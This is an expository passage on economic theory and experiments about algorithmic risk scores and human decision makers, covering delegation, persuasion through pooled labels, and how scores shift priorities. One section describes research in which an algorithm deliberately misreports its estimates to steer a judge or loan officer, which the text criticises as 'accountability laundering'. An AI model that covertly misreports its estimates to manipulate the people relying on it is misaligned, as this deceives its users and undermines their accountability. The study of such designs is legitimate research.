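The designer and a second decision maker start with the same probability that an event will happen. The algorithm produces one of two predictions, which both see and use to update that probability. The designer then either makes the decision or hands it over. If the second decision maker gets the decision, they also see a private signal, which takes one of two values, and combine it correctly with the prediction before choosing.

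The payoffs can be anything, as long as each party prefers to act if the event is coming and hold back if it isn't. Each party therefore has a single cutoff, *a*/(*a* + *m*) as before, calculated with its own values of *a* and *m*. Each knows the other's preferences and how reliable the signal is, and the designer can't pay the second decision maker for choosing one way or the other.

To see what the signal does, let *p* be the probability after the prediction. Suppose the signal is a warning sign that appears with probability *q* if the event is coming and with probability *f* if it isn't. For someone who shows the sign, the probability rises to

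*pq*/(*pq* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

Among the 300 people at 30% risk in the 1,000-person example, 90 will experience the event and 210 won't. Say a caseworker notices a sign in 70 of the 90 and in 30 of the 210. Of the 100 people with the sign, 70 will experience the event, so their risk is 70%. Of the other 200, 20 will, so their risk is 10%. The average across all 300 is still 30%, because the caseworker's private information sorts people more finely without changing how many will experience the event.

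Handing over the decision makes the designer better off exactly when one value of the signal puts the probability below both parties' cutoffs and the other value puts it above both (Xu, Proposition 1).

Private information is useful only if it changes what someone does. If the second decision maker would act whatever the signal, handing over the decision has the same result as an order to act, which the designer could have given anyway. The same is true if the second decision maker would always hold back. Handing over the decision can therefore help only if that person acts after one value of the signal and holds back after the other.

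For delegation to help, the designer must also agree with the second decision maker's choice after each signal. Suppose the second decision maker holds back after a reassuring signal, but the designer would still have acted. The designer would certainly have acted after a worrying signal too, so the designer wants to act on everyone in the group and can do that by deciding alone. The same reasoning applies in reverse to a designer who would hold back whatever the signal. When the two agree after each signal, the second decision maker does exactly what the designer would have done with the same information, while any blanket decision would have been wrong for some of the group.

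The two probabilities must therefore be further apart than the two cutoffs, which Xu states as a corollary. So an agent with very different aims needs very good information to be worth trusting. A wide gap isn't enough, though. If the sign split the 300 people into 200 at 45% and 100 at 0%, the 45-point gap would be wider than the 30-point disagreement interval, but a caseworker with a cutoff of 0.5 would still act on nobody.

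### What private information does to the 1,000-person example

The designer still counts a missed case as four false alarms and has a cutoff of 0.2, and the second decision maker counts the errors equally and has a cutoff of 0.5. These are the designer's expected losses on the two groups with higher risk:

| Group | What the second decision maker can tell | Designer decides | Second decision maker decides |
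|---|---|---|---|
| 300 people at 30% | Nothing more | 210 | 360 |
| 300 people at 30% | 100 are at 70%, 200 at 10% | 210 | 110 |
| 300 people at 30% | 150 are at 45%, 150 at 15% | 210 | 360 |
| 200 people at 60% | Nothing more | 80 | 80 |
| 200 people at 60% | 100 are at 40%, 100 at 80% | 80 | 180 |
| 200 people at 60% | 80 are at 15%, 120 at 90% | 80 | 60 |

Both parties hold back on the 500 people at 10% risk, which adds 200 to every total. A designer who decides alone therefore loses 490, as before.

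With the 70% and 10% split, the second decision maker acts on 100 people, raises 30 false alarms and misses 20 cases. The designer's loss on the 30% group is 30 + 4 × 20 = 110. If the second decision maker knows nothing more about the other groups, the designer's total loss falls to 390, which is 100 less than if the designer made the decision.

The split between 45% and 15% is also informative, and the designer could use it. Acting only on the 150 people at 45% would reduce the loss on the full group of 300 from 210 to 172.5. But the second decision maker holds back on all 300, so the total loss under delegation stays at 640. The split never affects a decision, and an observer could not tell that it existed.

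More information can also do harm. With no further information, both parties would act on the whole 60% group, for a loss of 80. Once the second decision maker can tell which 100 people are at 40%, they stop acting on those people. That adds 40 missed cases and removes 60 false alarms, so the designer's loss on the group rises to 180. Xu's Proposition 3 describes this situation, which can arise when the prediction alone would have led both parties to take the action the designer favours more, and the second decision maker goes from knowing very little to knowing a moderate amount. Even better information can undo the harm. If the signal split the same group into 80 people at 15% and 120 at 90%, the parties would agree on whether to act for each person, and the loss would fall to 60.

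A better-informed second decision maker never hurts a designer who is free to take the decision back, because the designer can always ignore the new information and decide as before (Proposition 4). For the 60% group, the designer's loss would stay at 80 and then fall to 60 as the information improved, instead of rising from 80 to 180 before falling to 60.

Proposition 6 covers what happens when the second decision maker's values move further from the designer's, so that the new disagreement interval contains the old one. If the private information stays the same, this never helps the designer and sometimes hurts. The harm increases in steps. In the 70% and 10% split, raising the second decision maker's cutoff from 0.5 to 0.65 changes nothing, but raising it to 0.75 means that nobody at 70% gets attention, and the designer's loss on the group rises from 110 to 360.

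The designer can hand over the decisions for some groups and keep the rest. Say the caseworker's information splits the 30% group into cases at 70% and 10%, and the 60% group into cases at 40% and 80%. Handing over every decision gives a total loss of 490, the same as keeping every decision, while handing over only the 30% group gives 390. The caseworker's judgement lowers the loss by 100 in the 30% group and raises it by 100 in the 60% group, so an average over the whole caseload would suggest that it made no difference.

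Allegheny County in Pennsylvania has a similar division of labour for reports of child maltreatment. As Xu describes it, reports with scores above certain thresholds go forward automatically, and a social worker decides the rest. The theory supports such a rule if social workers' private information is decisive for middling scores and only moderately good for the highest ones. We can't tell from the score whether their information fits this pattern.

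Some designers can't divide decisions this way because a law or professional norm requires a person to make all of them. Proposition 9 shows that, if the cutoffs differ and neither value of the private signal reveals the outcome with certainty, delegating is worse for the designer than deciding alone at some predicted probability. Xu applies this to Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk systems. Xu treats that requirement as an obligation always to delegate. The proposition shows only that such a probability exists, so a rule that keeps a person in charge might leave the designer only slightly worse off if few real cases have predictions near it.

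### Relaxing the assumptions

In this model, the designer knows the second decision maker's cutoff, which is a strong assumption. Suppose the caseworker can tell the 70% cases from the 10% cases, but the designer isn't sure whether the caseworker's cutoff is 0.5 or 0.75. Delegating the 30% group leads to a loss of 110 if the cutoff is 0.5 and 360 if it is 0.75, compared with 210 if the designer decides alone. The designer should therefore delegate only if the cutoff is more than 60% likely to be 0.5.

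The second decision maker may also be wrong about the private signal. If the caseworker's sign had nothing to do with risk, acting on the 100 people who show it would raise 70 false alarms and miss 60 cases, for a loss of 310 instead of 110. The caseworker would treat the same number of people and feel just as confident. Xu suggests that conflicting preferences may explain why people working with algorithms so often perform worse than expected. But people who share the designer's values and overrate their own hunches would also perform poorly, and the model excludes them by assumption. We would need evidence from actual decisions to tell these explanations apart.

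Proposition 6 also depends on information being free. In the 60% group, suppose an interview would reveal who is at 15% and who is at 90%, and each interview is as much trouble to the caseworker as 0.2 false alarms. An interview is worth only 0.1 false alarms to a caseworker with the designer's values, because acting on everyone was already nearly right, so this caseworker skips the interviews. A caseworker who counts both errors equally gains 0.28 per interview and does them. The designer's loss is 80 with the first caseworker and 60 with the second. Some disagreement can therefore help the designer, if it makes the agent less sure of the answer beforehand and more willing to check.

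The choice of permitted actions can have a similar effect. Ball and Gao (2024) studied an agent who must make an effort to become informed, and found that the best set of permitted actions may have a gap in the middle as well as a cap. The gap makes staying uninformed less attractive, and the cap limits the effect of the agent's bias afterwards. In the training example, an agency might forbid anything between 40 and 60 hours, so that a caseworker couldn't give everyone 50 without looking at the files.

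Payments could remove much of the conflict if they were possible. A second decision maker who counts the errors equally would adopt the designer's cutoff of 0.2 if each missed case also brought a penalty as unwelcome as three false alarms. The designer can usually observe missed cases, because the event happens and the log records no action. With the 45% and 15% split, this penalty would cut the designer's loss on the 30% group from 360 to 172.5. A firm might be able to do this with its own staff, but a legislature that fined judges for each released defendant who missed a court date would interfere with their independence.

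When the same parties deal with each other repeatedly, the designer's promises also matter. In *Relational delegation*, Alonso and Matouschek (2007) varied the principal's ability to keep a promise to leave decisions to the agent, then derived that ability from a relationship that continues indefinitely. They found that when the agent's bias is small, the principal should let the agent make any decision below a threshold. Outsourcing the decision can be best only if the principal's power to commit is weak enough. A hospital would have weak commitment if it told its clerks to use their judgement and then reversed them whenever it disagreed.

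Computer scientists have studied how much a principal can secure with simple rules. Hajiaghayi and Shin describe a 2018 result by Jon and Robert Kleinberg about an agent who sees several options and proposes one. If the principal can check the proposal's value to her, and accepts it only if that value exceeds a suitable threshold, she gets on average at least half of what she would get by seeing every option herself. She needs to know how the options' values are distributed. Without that knowledge, no rule can guarantee her any fixed share when there is only one agent. In a 2024 model, she can learn the distribution over many rounds, even when the agent plans ahead.

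Two models from 2025 change other assumptions. Hajiaghayi, Shin and two colleagues assume that checking a proposal costs money, so the agent may misreport its value when a check is unlikely. No rule can then guarantee a fixed share of what the principal would get with full information, although some rules come within a constant factor of the best achievable rule when the fixed cost of delegating is either high or low. A hospital that audits a sample of its clerks' overrides faces this kind of problem. Bechtel and Dughmi assume that several agents compete to have their proposals accepted. If the agents all have similar options, the principal's result approaches the ideal as their number grows, but this does little for a county with one judge.

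In all of these models, the informed agent is a person. *Designing Algorithmic Delegates* (Greenwood, Levy and colleagues, 2025) reverses the roles, so that a person decides whether to hand each task to a machine. The person and the machine want the same result but see different facts. Suppose people never use a flight-booking agent for business trips, because the right choice depends on an itinerary and company rules that the agent can't see. Its designer should then make it as good as possible at personal trips, even if it gets worse at business ones. Greenwood and colleagues prove that the best machine for such a partnership can outperform the best stand-alone machine by an arbitrarily large margin.

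Xu's designer can choose how informative the prediction is, as well as who decides. In *Persuasion Meets Delegation*, Kolotilin and Zapechelnyuk (2025) proved that, under standard assumptions about preferences, restricting an agent's information and restricting an agent's discretion are equivalent problems for a broad class of rules. A solution to one can therefore be translated into a solution to the other, but the two methods may not work equally well on the same judge or caseworker.

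## What theory says about designing the output for someone with other aims

A designer who must leave the decision to a judge or caseworker can still choose what that person learns from the model. The software could show an exact probability, sort people into "high" and "low" risk, recommend an action, or show nothing. These choices can lead to different decisions even when the model and the judge's or caseworker's values stay the same.

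Economists call one version of this problem Bayesian persuasion, after a 2011 paper by Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow. One party designs a signal, and another sees it and chooses an action. The designer commits to a rule for producing the signal before any case arrives. The other party knows the rule and correctly works out the risk behind each signal, so the designer can't deceive them and can only hide some of the differences between cases.

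### Pooling people under one label

In the 1,000-person example, the designer wants action on everyone at 30% or 60% risk, but the second decision maker's cutoff is 50%. Suppose the software shows only "high" or "low" instead of exact risks. It gives the "high" label to all 200 people at 60% and to 100 people drawn at random from the 300 at 30%. The "high" group then has 120 + 30 = 150 cases among 300 people, an average risk of exactly 50%. At that risk, the second decision maker is indifferent between acting and not acting. If they break ties in the designer's favor, as this theory usually assumes, they act on all 300.

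| What the software shows | People acted on | Designer's loss | Second decision maker's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 1,040 | 260 |
| Exact risks | 200 | 640 | 220 |
| "High" for the 60% group and 100 of the 30% group | 300 | 590 | 260 |
| "High" for all of the 60% and 30% groups | 0 | 1,040 | 260 |

Pooling works because each person at 60% is 10 points above the second decision maker's cutoff and each person at 30% is 20 points below it, so two people at 60% can offset one at 30%. If the designer labels everyone at 30% "high" as well, the average risk in the "high" group falls to 42%. The second decision maker then acts on nobody, and the designer does as badly as with no model.

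This design helps the designer but hurts the second decision maker, whose loss, on their own equal weights, rises from 220 to 260. That is the same loss they would have without the model, so they could ignore the software and be no worse off. The designer's loss would then return to 1,040. A more generous designer might pool only 50 people. The "high" label would then mean a 54% risk, and the losses would be 615 for the designer and 240 for the second decision maker.

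The designer also needs to know the second decision maker's cutoff. If it is 0.52 instead of 0.5, a second decision maker who sees exact risks still acts on the 60% group, but one who sees the pooled label acts on nobody. Pooling 100 people gains the designer 50 if the cutoff is 0.5 and loses 400 if it is 0.52. The designer would have to be about 89% sure that the cutoff is 0.5 to break even on average. Pooling 50 people halves the gain but works for any cutoff up to 0.54.

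The designer's commitment to the published rule is just as important. Once the second decision maker trusts the "high" label, the designer has an incentive to give it to more people at 30%, because acting on each one lowers the designer's expected loss by 0.5. A second decision maker who suspects this will take "high" to mean 42% and do nothing. The designer may therefore benefit from an outside auditor who confirms that the software follows the rule.

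The second decision maker knows the rule from the start, so discovering it can't defeat this kind of persuasion. An official who has to answer for a decision could still reasonably object that the agency has a more exact estimate and won't share it. Pooling fails if the official can get that estimate elsewhere. The random draw is also hard to defend to the public, because it gives people with the same risk different labels. A designer who could make the decisions directly wouldn't need to persuade anyone and would have a loss of 490.

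### When the most accurate prediction is not the best one

In *Persuasion, Delegation, and Private Information in Algorithm-Assisted Decisions*, Xu shows that a designer who can make the decision herself does not always want the most accurate prediction available. The prediction affects both her own choice and, if she delegates, how the other person uses their private information.

The best available algorithm puts 300 of 500 new people at 10% risk and the other 200 at 60%. The designer's cutoff is still 0.2 and the caseworker's is still 0.5. The caseworker can also spot a warning sign, which appears in 80% of the people who will experience the event and 20% of those who won't.

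With the accurate prediction, the sign doesn't change any decision in the 10% group. The 78 people in that group who show it have a risk of 31%, which is high enough for the designer to want to act but too low for the caseworker. The designer therefore loses 120 on this group whoever decides. She acts on the whole 60% group herself and loses 80 there, for a total loss of 200.

Now suppose the algorithm moves 75 people from the 60% group into the "low" group, which then has 375 people and 75 cases, a risk of 20%. Among the 120 people in this group who show the sign, the risk is exactly 50%, so the caseworker, who again settles ties in the designer's favour, acts on them. The designer's loss on the "low" group is 120, and acting on the 125 people still labelled "high" adds 50, for a total of 170. The designer gains because the "low" label is now less reassuring, which leads the caseworker to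 use the sign.

| Prediction | Designer's loss if she can choose who decides | Designer's loss if the caseworker must decide |
|---|---|---|
| None | 190 | 190 |
| Most accurate | 200 | 232 |
| Blurred "low" label | 170 | 190 |

The first two rows illustrate Xu's Proposition 10, that having no algorithm can be better than having the most accurate one. With no prediction, everyone starts at 30%. The sign then splits them into 190 people at 63% and 310 at about 10%. The two parties agree about both groups, but the accurate prediction makes them disagree.

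The last column shows the effect of requiring a human decision, the subject of Proposition 9. In the 60% group, 88 people don't show the sign, which lowers their risk to 27%. The caseworker doesn't act on these cases, although the designer would, so requiring the caseworker to decide every case raises the loss from 200 to 232. Propositions 9 and 10 hold under the same conditions, and both prove only that harmful cases exist.

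Proposition 8 gives the general rule for choosing the prediction. It depends on a tipping point, the predicted risk at which the warning sign is just enough to make the caseworker act. If *c* is the caseworker's cutoff, and the sign appears with probability *q* when the event is coming and *f* when it isn't, the tipping point is

*fc*/(*fc* + *q*(1 − *c*)),

which is 0.2 here. Just below it, the caseworker ignores the sign, and the designer expects to lose almost 0.8 per person. At the tipping point, the caseworker starts to use the sign, and the expected loss drops to 0.32.

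Whether blurring helps can be seen on a graph of the designer's expected loss per person against predicted risk. Blurring helps if the loss at the tipping point is below a straight line joining the points for the two most accurate predictions. In the example, the loss is 0.4 at both 10% and 60%, so the line is flat at 0.4, and the loss at the tipping point is lower, at 0.32. If the algorithm could instead sort the same 500 people into groups at 2% and 90%, the line would be at about 0.08 at the tipping point, which is below 0.32. Full accuracy would then be best, with a total loss of about 43. People with different values tend to agree about extreme risks, so the designer has little reason to blur them. A very weak prediction does no harm either, because it doesn't change what the caseworker does. A designer might therefore want to blur only moderately accurate predictions.

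The best design blurs only one of the two labels. The average risk of people given that label has to equal the tipping point, and making the other label more accurate never hurts the designer. If the overall average risk is above the tipping point, as it is here, the designer blurs the "low" label and keeps "high" as accurate as possible. If it is below, she does the reverse. The pooling of the 1,000 people is an example of the second case. Their average risk was 26%, and the tipping point was 50% because the second decision maker had no private information. If the overall average risk equals the tipping point, the best prediction contains no information.

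An agency that blurred the "low" label would have trouble defending the decision. In the example, the share of future cases labelled "low" rises from 20% to 50%, which would look like a serious fault in any ordinary accuracy test. The agency would have to tell 45 people who went on to experience the event that it had known they were in the riskier group. Xu leaves open whether users would detect such an algorithm and stop trusting it.

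### Recommendations that act as defaults

A recommendation can change a decision without adding any information. A judge who releases a defendant against the software's advice may expect more blame if the defendant then commits a crime. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) models this blame as an extra penalty for mistakes made by going against the recommendation. Apart from this penalty, the designer and the decision maker in the model have the same values.

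The extra cost fits easily into the cutoff rule. Suppose the software recommends acting, and a missed case would bring extra blame *d*. The cutoff falls from *a*/(*a* + *m*) to

*a*/(*a* + *m* + *d*).

If the software advises against acting, and a false alarm would bring the same extra blame, the cutoff rises to (*a* + *d*)/(*a* + *m* + *d*). For a judge who weighs both errors equally and fears the blame as much as the error itself, the cutoff is one third after advice to detain and two thirds after advice to release.

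The blame may come from audits, malpractice suits or a manager who asks why someone hired a candidate the software rejected. It can also be psychological, because people often feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain and may measure both against what would have happened if they had followed the advice. If losses count double, *d* equals the ordinary cost of the mistake. McLaughlin and Spiess expect the pressure to be uneven in many jobs. A judge who needlessly detains someone is unlikely to face criticism, because nobody sees how the defendant would have behaved after release.

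When the two parties share the same values, this pressure can only hurt the designer, because it leads people to disregard what they know. Suppose a caseworker has the designer's cutoff of 0.2, which counts a missed case as four false alarms, and can divide the 30% group into 100 people at 70% risk and 200 at 10%. Without a recommendation, the caseworker acts on the first 100, for a loss of 110. If the software recommends acting on all 300, and the blame for a missed case is as bad as six more false alarms, the caseworker's cutoff falls to 1/11, or about 9%. The caseworker then acts on everyone, including the 200 people they know to be at low risk, and the loss rises to 210. McLaughlin and Spiess prove that in some settings every possible recommendation rule is worse than no assistance.

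When the parties' values differ, the same pressure can help the designer, as McLaughlin and Spiess briefly note. In the 1,000-person example, the second decision maker won't act at 30%. If ignoring a recommendation to act brings blame that is as bad for them as three false alarms, their cutoff falls from 0.5 to 0.2, the same as the designer's. They then act on all 500 people the designer wants them to act on, and the designer's loss falls to 490, compared with 590 from pooling, without the software having to hide anything. But the second decision maker is worse off, with a loss of 340 on their own weights. If the blame grows large enough, they will also ignore private information that the designer would have wanted them to use.

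McLaughlin and Spiess suggest recommending an action less often if people follow that recommendation too readily. They also show that the best recommendation can differ from the decision the algorithm should make if it were in charge. In their example, the algorithm and the person each receive a number between 0 and 1, and the event happens if the two add up to at least 1. If the person doesn't fear blame, the algorithm should recommend caution when its own number is above one half, however bad each of the two possible errors would be. The person then takes into account how bad each error would be.

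Another remedy is to let the algorithm answer with a neutral "don't know" that exposes the person to no extra blame. McLaughlin and Spiess prove that with this option, some recommendation rule lets the person and the algorithm together do at least as well as either would alone. If the software shows scores instead of recommendations, they suggest withholding the middle ones. A score just above the cutoff gives little information about which action is better, but a judge who fears making a mistake may still read it as advice to detain. They compare this to Bayesian persuasion, except that withholding a score here also changes how much the judge fears a mistake. For a judge with no such fear, withholding the score would only make decisions worse, so the designer again has to know whom the software is advising.

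### Steering someone with false numbers

In *Decision-aid or Controller?*, Xu and the computer scientist Sarah Dean ask how far an algorithm could control decisions if its designer let it misreport its own estimates. One of their examples is a loan manager who underestimates high probabilities. When told that an applicant has an 80% chance of repaying, the manager decides as if the chance were 67%. If the algorithm reports 94% instead, the manager makes the right decision for an 80% chance.

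This works if and only if some report would lead the person to the decision the designer wants. The algorithm can learn a person's habits from past decisions, even those made when it reported honestly. In Xu and Dean's main example, past records are enough to learn these habits if they cover a varied enough set of people and include two who look the same to the decision maker but received different recommendations.

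The same method could correct for prejudice, but the algorithm would have to misreport by group. Xu and Dean describe a judge who is more lenient towards women. To get a decision of 0.4 for both a man and a woman who deserve the same treatment, the algorithm reports 0.64 for him and 0.27 for her. Both reports are false, and each defendant would have good reason to complain about theirs.

Steering of this kind stops working once the person notices. Suppose a loan officer wants to treat certain applicants as if their odds of repaying were twice the true odds. An applicant with a 50% chance of repaying is then treated as if the chance were 67%. To bring the decision back to 50%, the algorithm reports 33% instead. The officer works out what has happened, adjusts and gets back to 67%. The algorithm then reports 20% and, after another round, 11%. If this continues without end, the algorithm reports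 zero for everyone who isn't certain to repay, and its reports are almost useless.

If both sides expect such tactics from the start, the algorithm's output can credibly convey only broad intervals, as with the caseworker who wanted extra training hours, or nothing at all if their aims are far enough apart. Rambachan and colleagues cite Cowgill and Stevenson (2020), who similarly conclude that people may be right to ignore predictions that a planner has manipulated.

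Steering can also be wrong when it succeeds. Xu and Dean warn of "accountability laundering", in which the designer secretly determines a decision that the judge appears to make and is blamed for. A published pooling rule is less deceptive because the judge knows what the label means and can disregard it, a choice that secret steering removes. Secret steering could also do more damage than the model suggests, because Xu and Dean assume that the judge has no private information. A real judge might have a good reason to be lenient, such as something said in court, and an algorithm that treated the leniency as bias would counteract it.

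### Disclosure instead of withholding

A planner can also face private firms that choose both the algorithm and the action. Rambachan and colleagues study this problem in hiring, where some firms want to discriminate against a disadvantaged group. Suppose the planner can regulate which facts about applicants the firms may use. More facts help every firm predict who will do the job well, but they also give discriminating firms more ways to screen the group out. When people make the decisions unaided, the planner's best policy restricts the use of some facts, and some discrimination remains.

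The best policy changes if firms use algorithms and disclose the data, the training procedure and the rule that turns predictions into decisions. The planner can then let the algorithm use any fact that helps predict performance, and require firms with the same prediction function to select applicants by the same rule. In the model, this policy removes all discrimination without making predictions less accurate.

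That result assumes that the two groups perform equally well on average after accounting for the facts in the data, and that everyone agrees on what counts as good performance. It also assumes that decisions follow the disclosed rule. If a hiring manager can override the rule because of an impression from an interview, the planner again can't tell prejudice from information. Disclosure is therefore a better alternative to withholding when the second decision maker has little private information or little discretion.

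Withholding facts about a group can increase the bias it is meant to prevent. *On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions* (Gillis, McLaughlin and Spiess, 2021) considers someone who overestimates the difference between two groups. For example, an employer might believe that women score 10 points lower than men on a test when their average scores are equal. If the software shows one average for men and women together, the employer may adjust both estimates by the same amount and still believe in the 10-point gap, whereas seeing separate averages would narrow it.

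Gillis and colleagues also report preliminary results from an experiment in which participants estimated people's scores on a maths test. Participants who saw averages for men and women combined rated women lower than men on average, although women had done better. When participants saw separate averages for each, the difference was indistinguishable from zero. The participants seem to have misjudged how education relates to test scores for men and women, and showed little sign of rating a woman below a man with a similar profile. Better information can correct a mistake like this, but it wouldn't change the mind of a manager who knows that women do equally well and still prefers to hire men.

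### When a misaligned assistant helps the person choosing

In the pooling example, hiding information helped the designer and hurt the second decision maker. Song and colleagues show that limiting what the chooser sees can also help the chooser. In their model, the person picking from the algorithm's short list is sometimes wrong about which option they would like best.

Alice is choosing between three routes. She would be happiest with the first, but 10% of the time she mistakes the second for the best. She never confuses the first with the third. Suppose a map application shows her only the two routes it ranks highest. If it ranks the first and third above the second, she always picks the right one. If it shared her ranking, it would show her the first and second, and she would pick the wrong one 10% of the time.

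When only one option has any value to the person, Song and colleagues prove that the best assistant ranks it first and puts all the others in the reverse of the person's own order. The assistant's mistakes then remove the tempting alternatives. The result depends on the assistant getting the favourite right, since moving it down the list always hurts. Swapping options that are nearly as good as the favourite also hurts. People who often misjudge their own preferences benefit less from an assistant that ranks options differently than they do, because they may pick the wrong option even from an easy list.

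Success here is measured by Alice's own preferences, so her gain doesn't justify designing the output to change what she values. The algorithm isn't designed to outwit her either. But one assistant usually serves many people, and its designer may have to favour some over others. If 99% of users have one set of preferences and 1% have the opposite, the assistant that produces the most total benefit will follow the majority and can leave the minority worse off than if they had chosen unaided. Song and colleagues find that a little randomness in the list can sometimes make every type of user better off than they would be choosing alone. A minority user will probably recognise a favourite that appears by chance, while most other users will ignore it.

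## Laboratory experiments on how scores change people's priorities

Seeing a risk score for every defendant may change a judge's priorities as well as the judge's beliefs, whether or not the model's designer intended that. The judge may start to care more about risk and less about the harm of keeping someone in jail. Most of the theory so far leaves out this effect because it treats the second decision maker's values as fixed. It assumes that a score changes what the judge believes about a defendant, and that the judge then applies the same cutoff as before.

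A decision alone doesn't show whether a score changed someone's estimate of the risk or their priorities. Suppose a judge with a cutoff of 40% thinks a defendant's risk is 35%, then sees a score of 45% and detains him. She may have raised her estimate to 45% and kept her cutoff, or kept her estimate and lowered her cutoff to 30%. Either kind of change could also explain the results of Sonja Starr's 2014 experiment with 83 law students. Green and Chen (2021), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, report that her students gave a high-risk defendant a longer sentence when they saw a risk assessment, and a low-risk defendant a shorter one.

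### Pretrial release and government loans

Green and Chen designed an experiment to separate the two. In May 2020 they recruited Americans on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and kept the 2,140 who passed their comprehension and attention checks. 1,040 considered defendants awaiting trial, and 1,100 considered applications for government home improvement loans. A tutorial explained the competing aims. Detaining a defendant prevents missed court dates and new arrests but takes away the defendant's liberty. Refusing a loan avoids a default but denies help to someone who may have no affordable alternative.

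In each setting, three quarters of the participants made decisions about 30 people, and the rest estimated the risk for 40 people. About half of each group saw only a short profile of each person, and the other half also saw a risk score. The score ran from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 and came with no recommended action. The scores came from models that Green and Chen had trained on real records. These models ranked about 67% of pairs correctly for defendants and 69% for borrowers, compared with 58% for Epic's no-show score.

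No participant both estimated risk and made decisions, because asking for an estimate would have drawn attention to risk even without a score. Green and Chen instead used one group's average estimate for each defendant as a proxy for what the other group believed. They could then compare decisions at the same believed risk. If a score only informs people, a defendant they believe has a 30% risk should be equally likely to be detained whether or not they saw a score.

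The scores made estimates more accurate in both settings. The average estimate for defendants fell slightly, from 40.6% to 38.9%. For loan applicants it fell from 38.5% to 24.3%, much closer to the roughly 15% of applicants in the sample who had defaulted. Participants rejected 22.1% of applications without the score and 23.1% with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance, even though such a large drop in the estimates would be expected to produce many more approvals.

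The table gives the chance of a negative decision at several levels of believed risk, estimated with the statistical model that Green and Chen fitted to the decisions.

| Believed risk | Detained, no score | Detained, score shown | Loan rejected, no score | Loan rejected, score shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11% | 5% | 3% | 6% |
| 30% | 28% | 22% | 9% | 19% |
| 50% | 56% | 61% | 24% | 46% |
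| 70% | 81% | 90% | 51% | 75% |

Participants who saw the loan score were more likely to reject an applicant at every level of risk. The risk at which they were as likely to reject as to approve fell from about 69% to about 53%. If we treat that point as the group's cutoff, the weight they gave a default roughly doubled, from about 0.45 to about 0.9 times the weight they gave a needless refusal.

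The pretrial score instead reduced detention for people at low risk and increased it for people at high risk. Each extra 10 percentage points of believed risk multiplied the odds of detention by 1.82 without the score and by 2.39 with it. But the believed risk at which participants were equally likely to detain or release someone barely changed, from about 46% to about 45%.

Green and Chen then ran simulations on more than 4,000 other loan applicants and a similar number of defendants, to separate the effect of the new decision rule from that of the new estimates. If the loan score had changed only the estimates, the rejection rate would have fallen from 22.2% to 14.9%. With the new decision rule as well, it rose to 23.2%. An agency that introduced this score to correct its staff's pessimism and help more low-income homeowners would have made slightly fewer loans, an outcome that neither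 the agency nor its staff would have chosen.

In the simulation, the new rule reduced detention by 4.9 percentage points for white defendants and 3.0 for Black defendants, which widened the gap between them from 5.6 points to 7.5. The participants' actual decisions showed the same tendency. Detention fell from 38.7% to 35.9% for white defendants and from 47.7% to 45.5% for Black defendants. The loan records did not include race.

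### Did the weights really change?

The participants did not report any change in their priorities when Green and Chen asked them afterwards to divide 100 points among four considerations that a judge or loan officer should weigh. In the loan setting, those who had seen no score gave the likelihood of repayment 41 points on average, and those who had seen one gave it 39. None of the differences in either setting was statistically significant. People who had seen a score expressed slightly less support for basing decisions on risk. Green and Chen conclude that participants did not notice the score's effect on them, but the participants' priorities may have stayed the same while something else changed their decisions.

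In the pretrial setting, a score could change detention decisions by bringing people's risk estimates closer together, without changing their priorities. If 100 people all detain anyone they believe to be above 45% risk, and their estimates for one defendant average 40% with a standard deviation of 20 points, about 40 of them will detain him. If a score halves that spread, only about 31 will. For a defendant whose estimates average 60%, the same change raises the number from about 77 to 93. Detention falls at low risk and rises at high risk, as it did in the experiment, although nobody's cutoff has changed. The average spread that Green and Chen report, about 22 points, combines people who saw the score with people who didn't, so it doesn't show whether the score brought estimates closer together.

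Green and Chen consider a similar explanation, that the score made people more confident in their estimates. They reject it because participants' reported confidence did not change and it can't explain the loan results. They add that even if this explanation were right, the effect would be the same, since risk would count for more in deciding who goes to jail. That is true for defendants, but a judge who keeps the same cutoff and has a better estimate hasn't changed her values, and a designer who wanted to inform her would have succeeded.

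The loan result is harder to explain without a change in weights, but this assumes that the people making decisions revised their beliefs as much as the people making estimates. The estimators had a reason to follow the score because they could earn up to $1 for accuracy on top of a $3 fee, while the deciders had no such bonus. If the deciders had ignored the score and remained pessimistic, their rejection rate would have stayed the same, which would have been misinterpreted as a greater aversion to risk.

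Green and Chen reply that almost half of the applicants whose estimated risk fell faced more rejections, and that a score is unlikely to lower one group's estimates while raising another's. This reply is weak, because chance alone would produce more rejections for about half the applicants if the score had no effect on decisions. Rejections fell most, or rose least, for the applicants whose estimates fell most, which is better evidence that the deciders used the score. An extra 10-point drop in the estimate went with about 4 fewer rejections per 100 decisions. The deciders therefore responded to the score, though perhaps less than the estimators did. The experiment is good evidence that a score can change the weights people apply, but the doubling may overstate how much.

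### Race and the use of scores

A score can also have unequal effects by changing people's estimates, without any change in weights. *Disparate Interactions* (Green and Chen, 2019) reports a June 2018 experiment in which 554 Mechanical Turk participants each estimated the risk for 25 defendants. On average, the score moved the mean estimate 61% of the way from its unaided level to the score itself.

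When the score was higher than participants' unaided estimate, its influence was 0.68 for Black defendants and 0.54 for white ones. With a score of 50%, an unaided estimate of 40% would rise to about 47% for a Black defendant and 45% for a white one. When the score was lower, it had about the same influence for both. Participants also went above the score in 30% of their estimates about Black defendants and 22% of those about white defendants. Much of this second difference arose because the Black defendants more often had records of earlier arrests, convictions and missed court dates. The score already took those records into account, so participants counted them twice.

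A judge could therefore apply the same cutoff to everyone and still detain more Black defendants than the score alone would justify. An auditor who assumed the judge believed the score would wrongly conclude that the judge used a lower cutoff for Black defendants.

Green and Chen, in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, tested several possible remedies in March 2019, with 1,156 participants estimating pretrial risk and 732 estimating loan defaults. Some saw an explanation of the score, some learned the true outcome after each estimate, and some found the score already filled in as their answer. Others made their own estimate first, then saw the score and could revise. This last method produced the most accurate estimates in both settings and cut the racial difference in upward influence to 0.07, compared with 0.38 when participants simply saw the score. Learning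 the outcomes made people less accurate than simply seeing the score, apparently because they began to answer 0% or 100%.

Asking people for a first estimate might increase the weight they put on risk, even though it looks like an easy improvement. Green and Chen kept estimating and deciding apart in their later experiment for this reason. The 2019 participants made no decisions, so we don't know whether the method that best improves people's estimates also changes their priorities.

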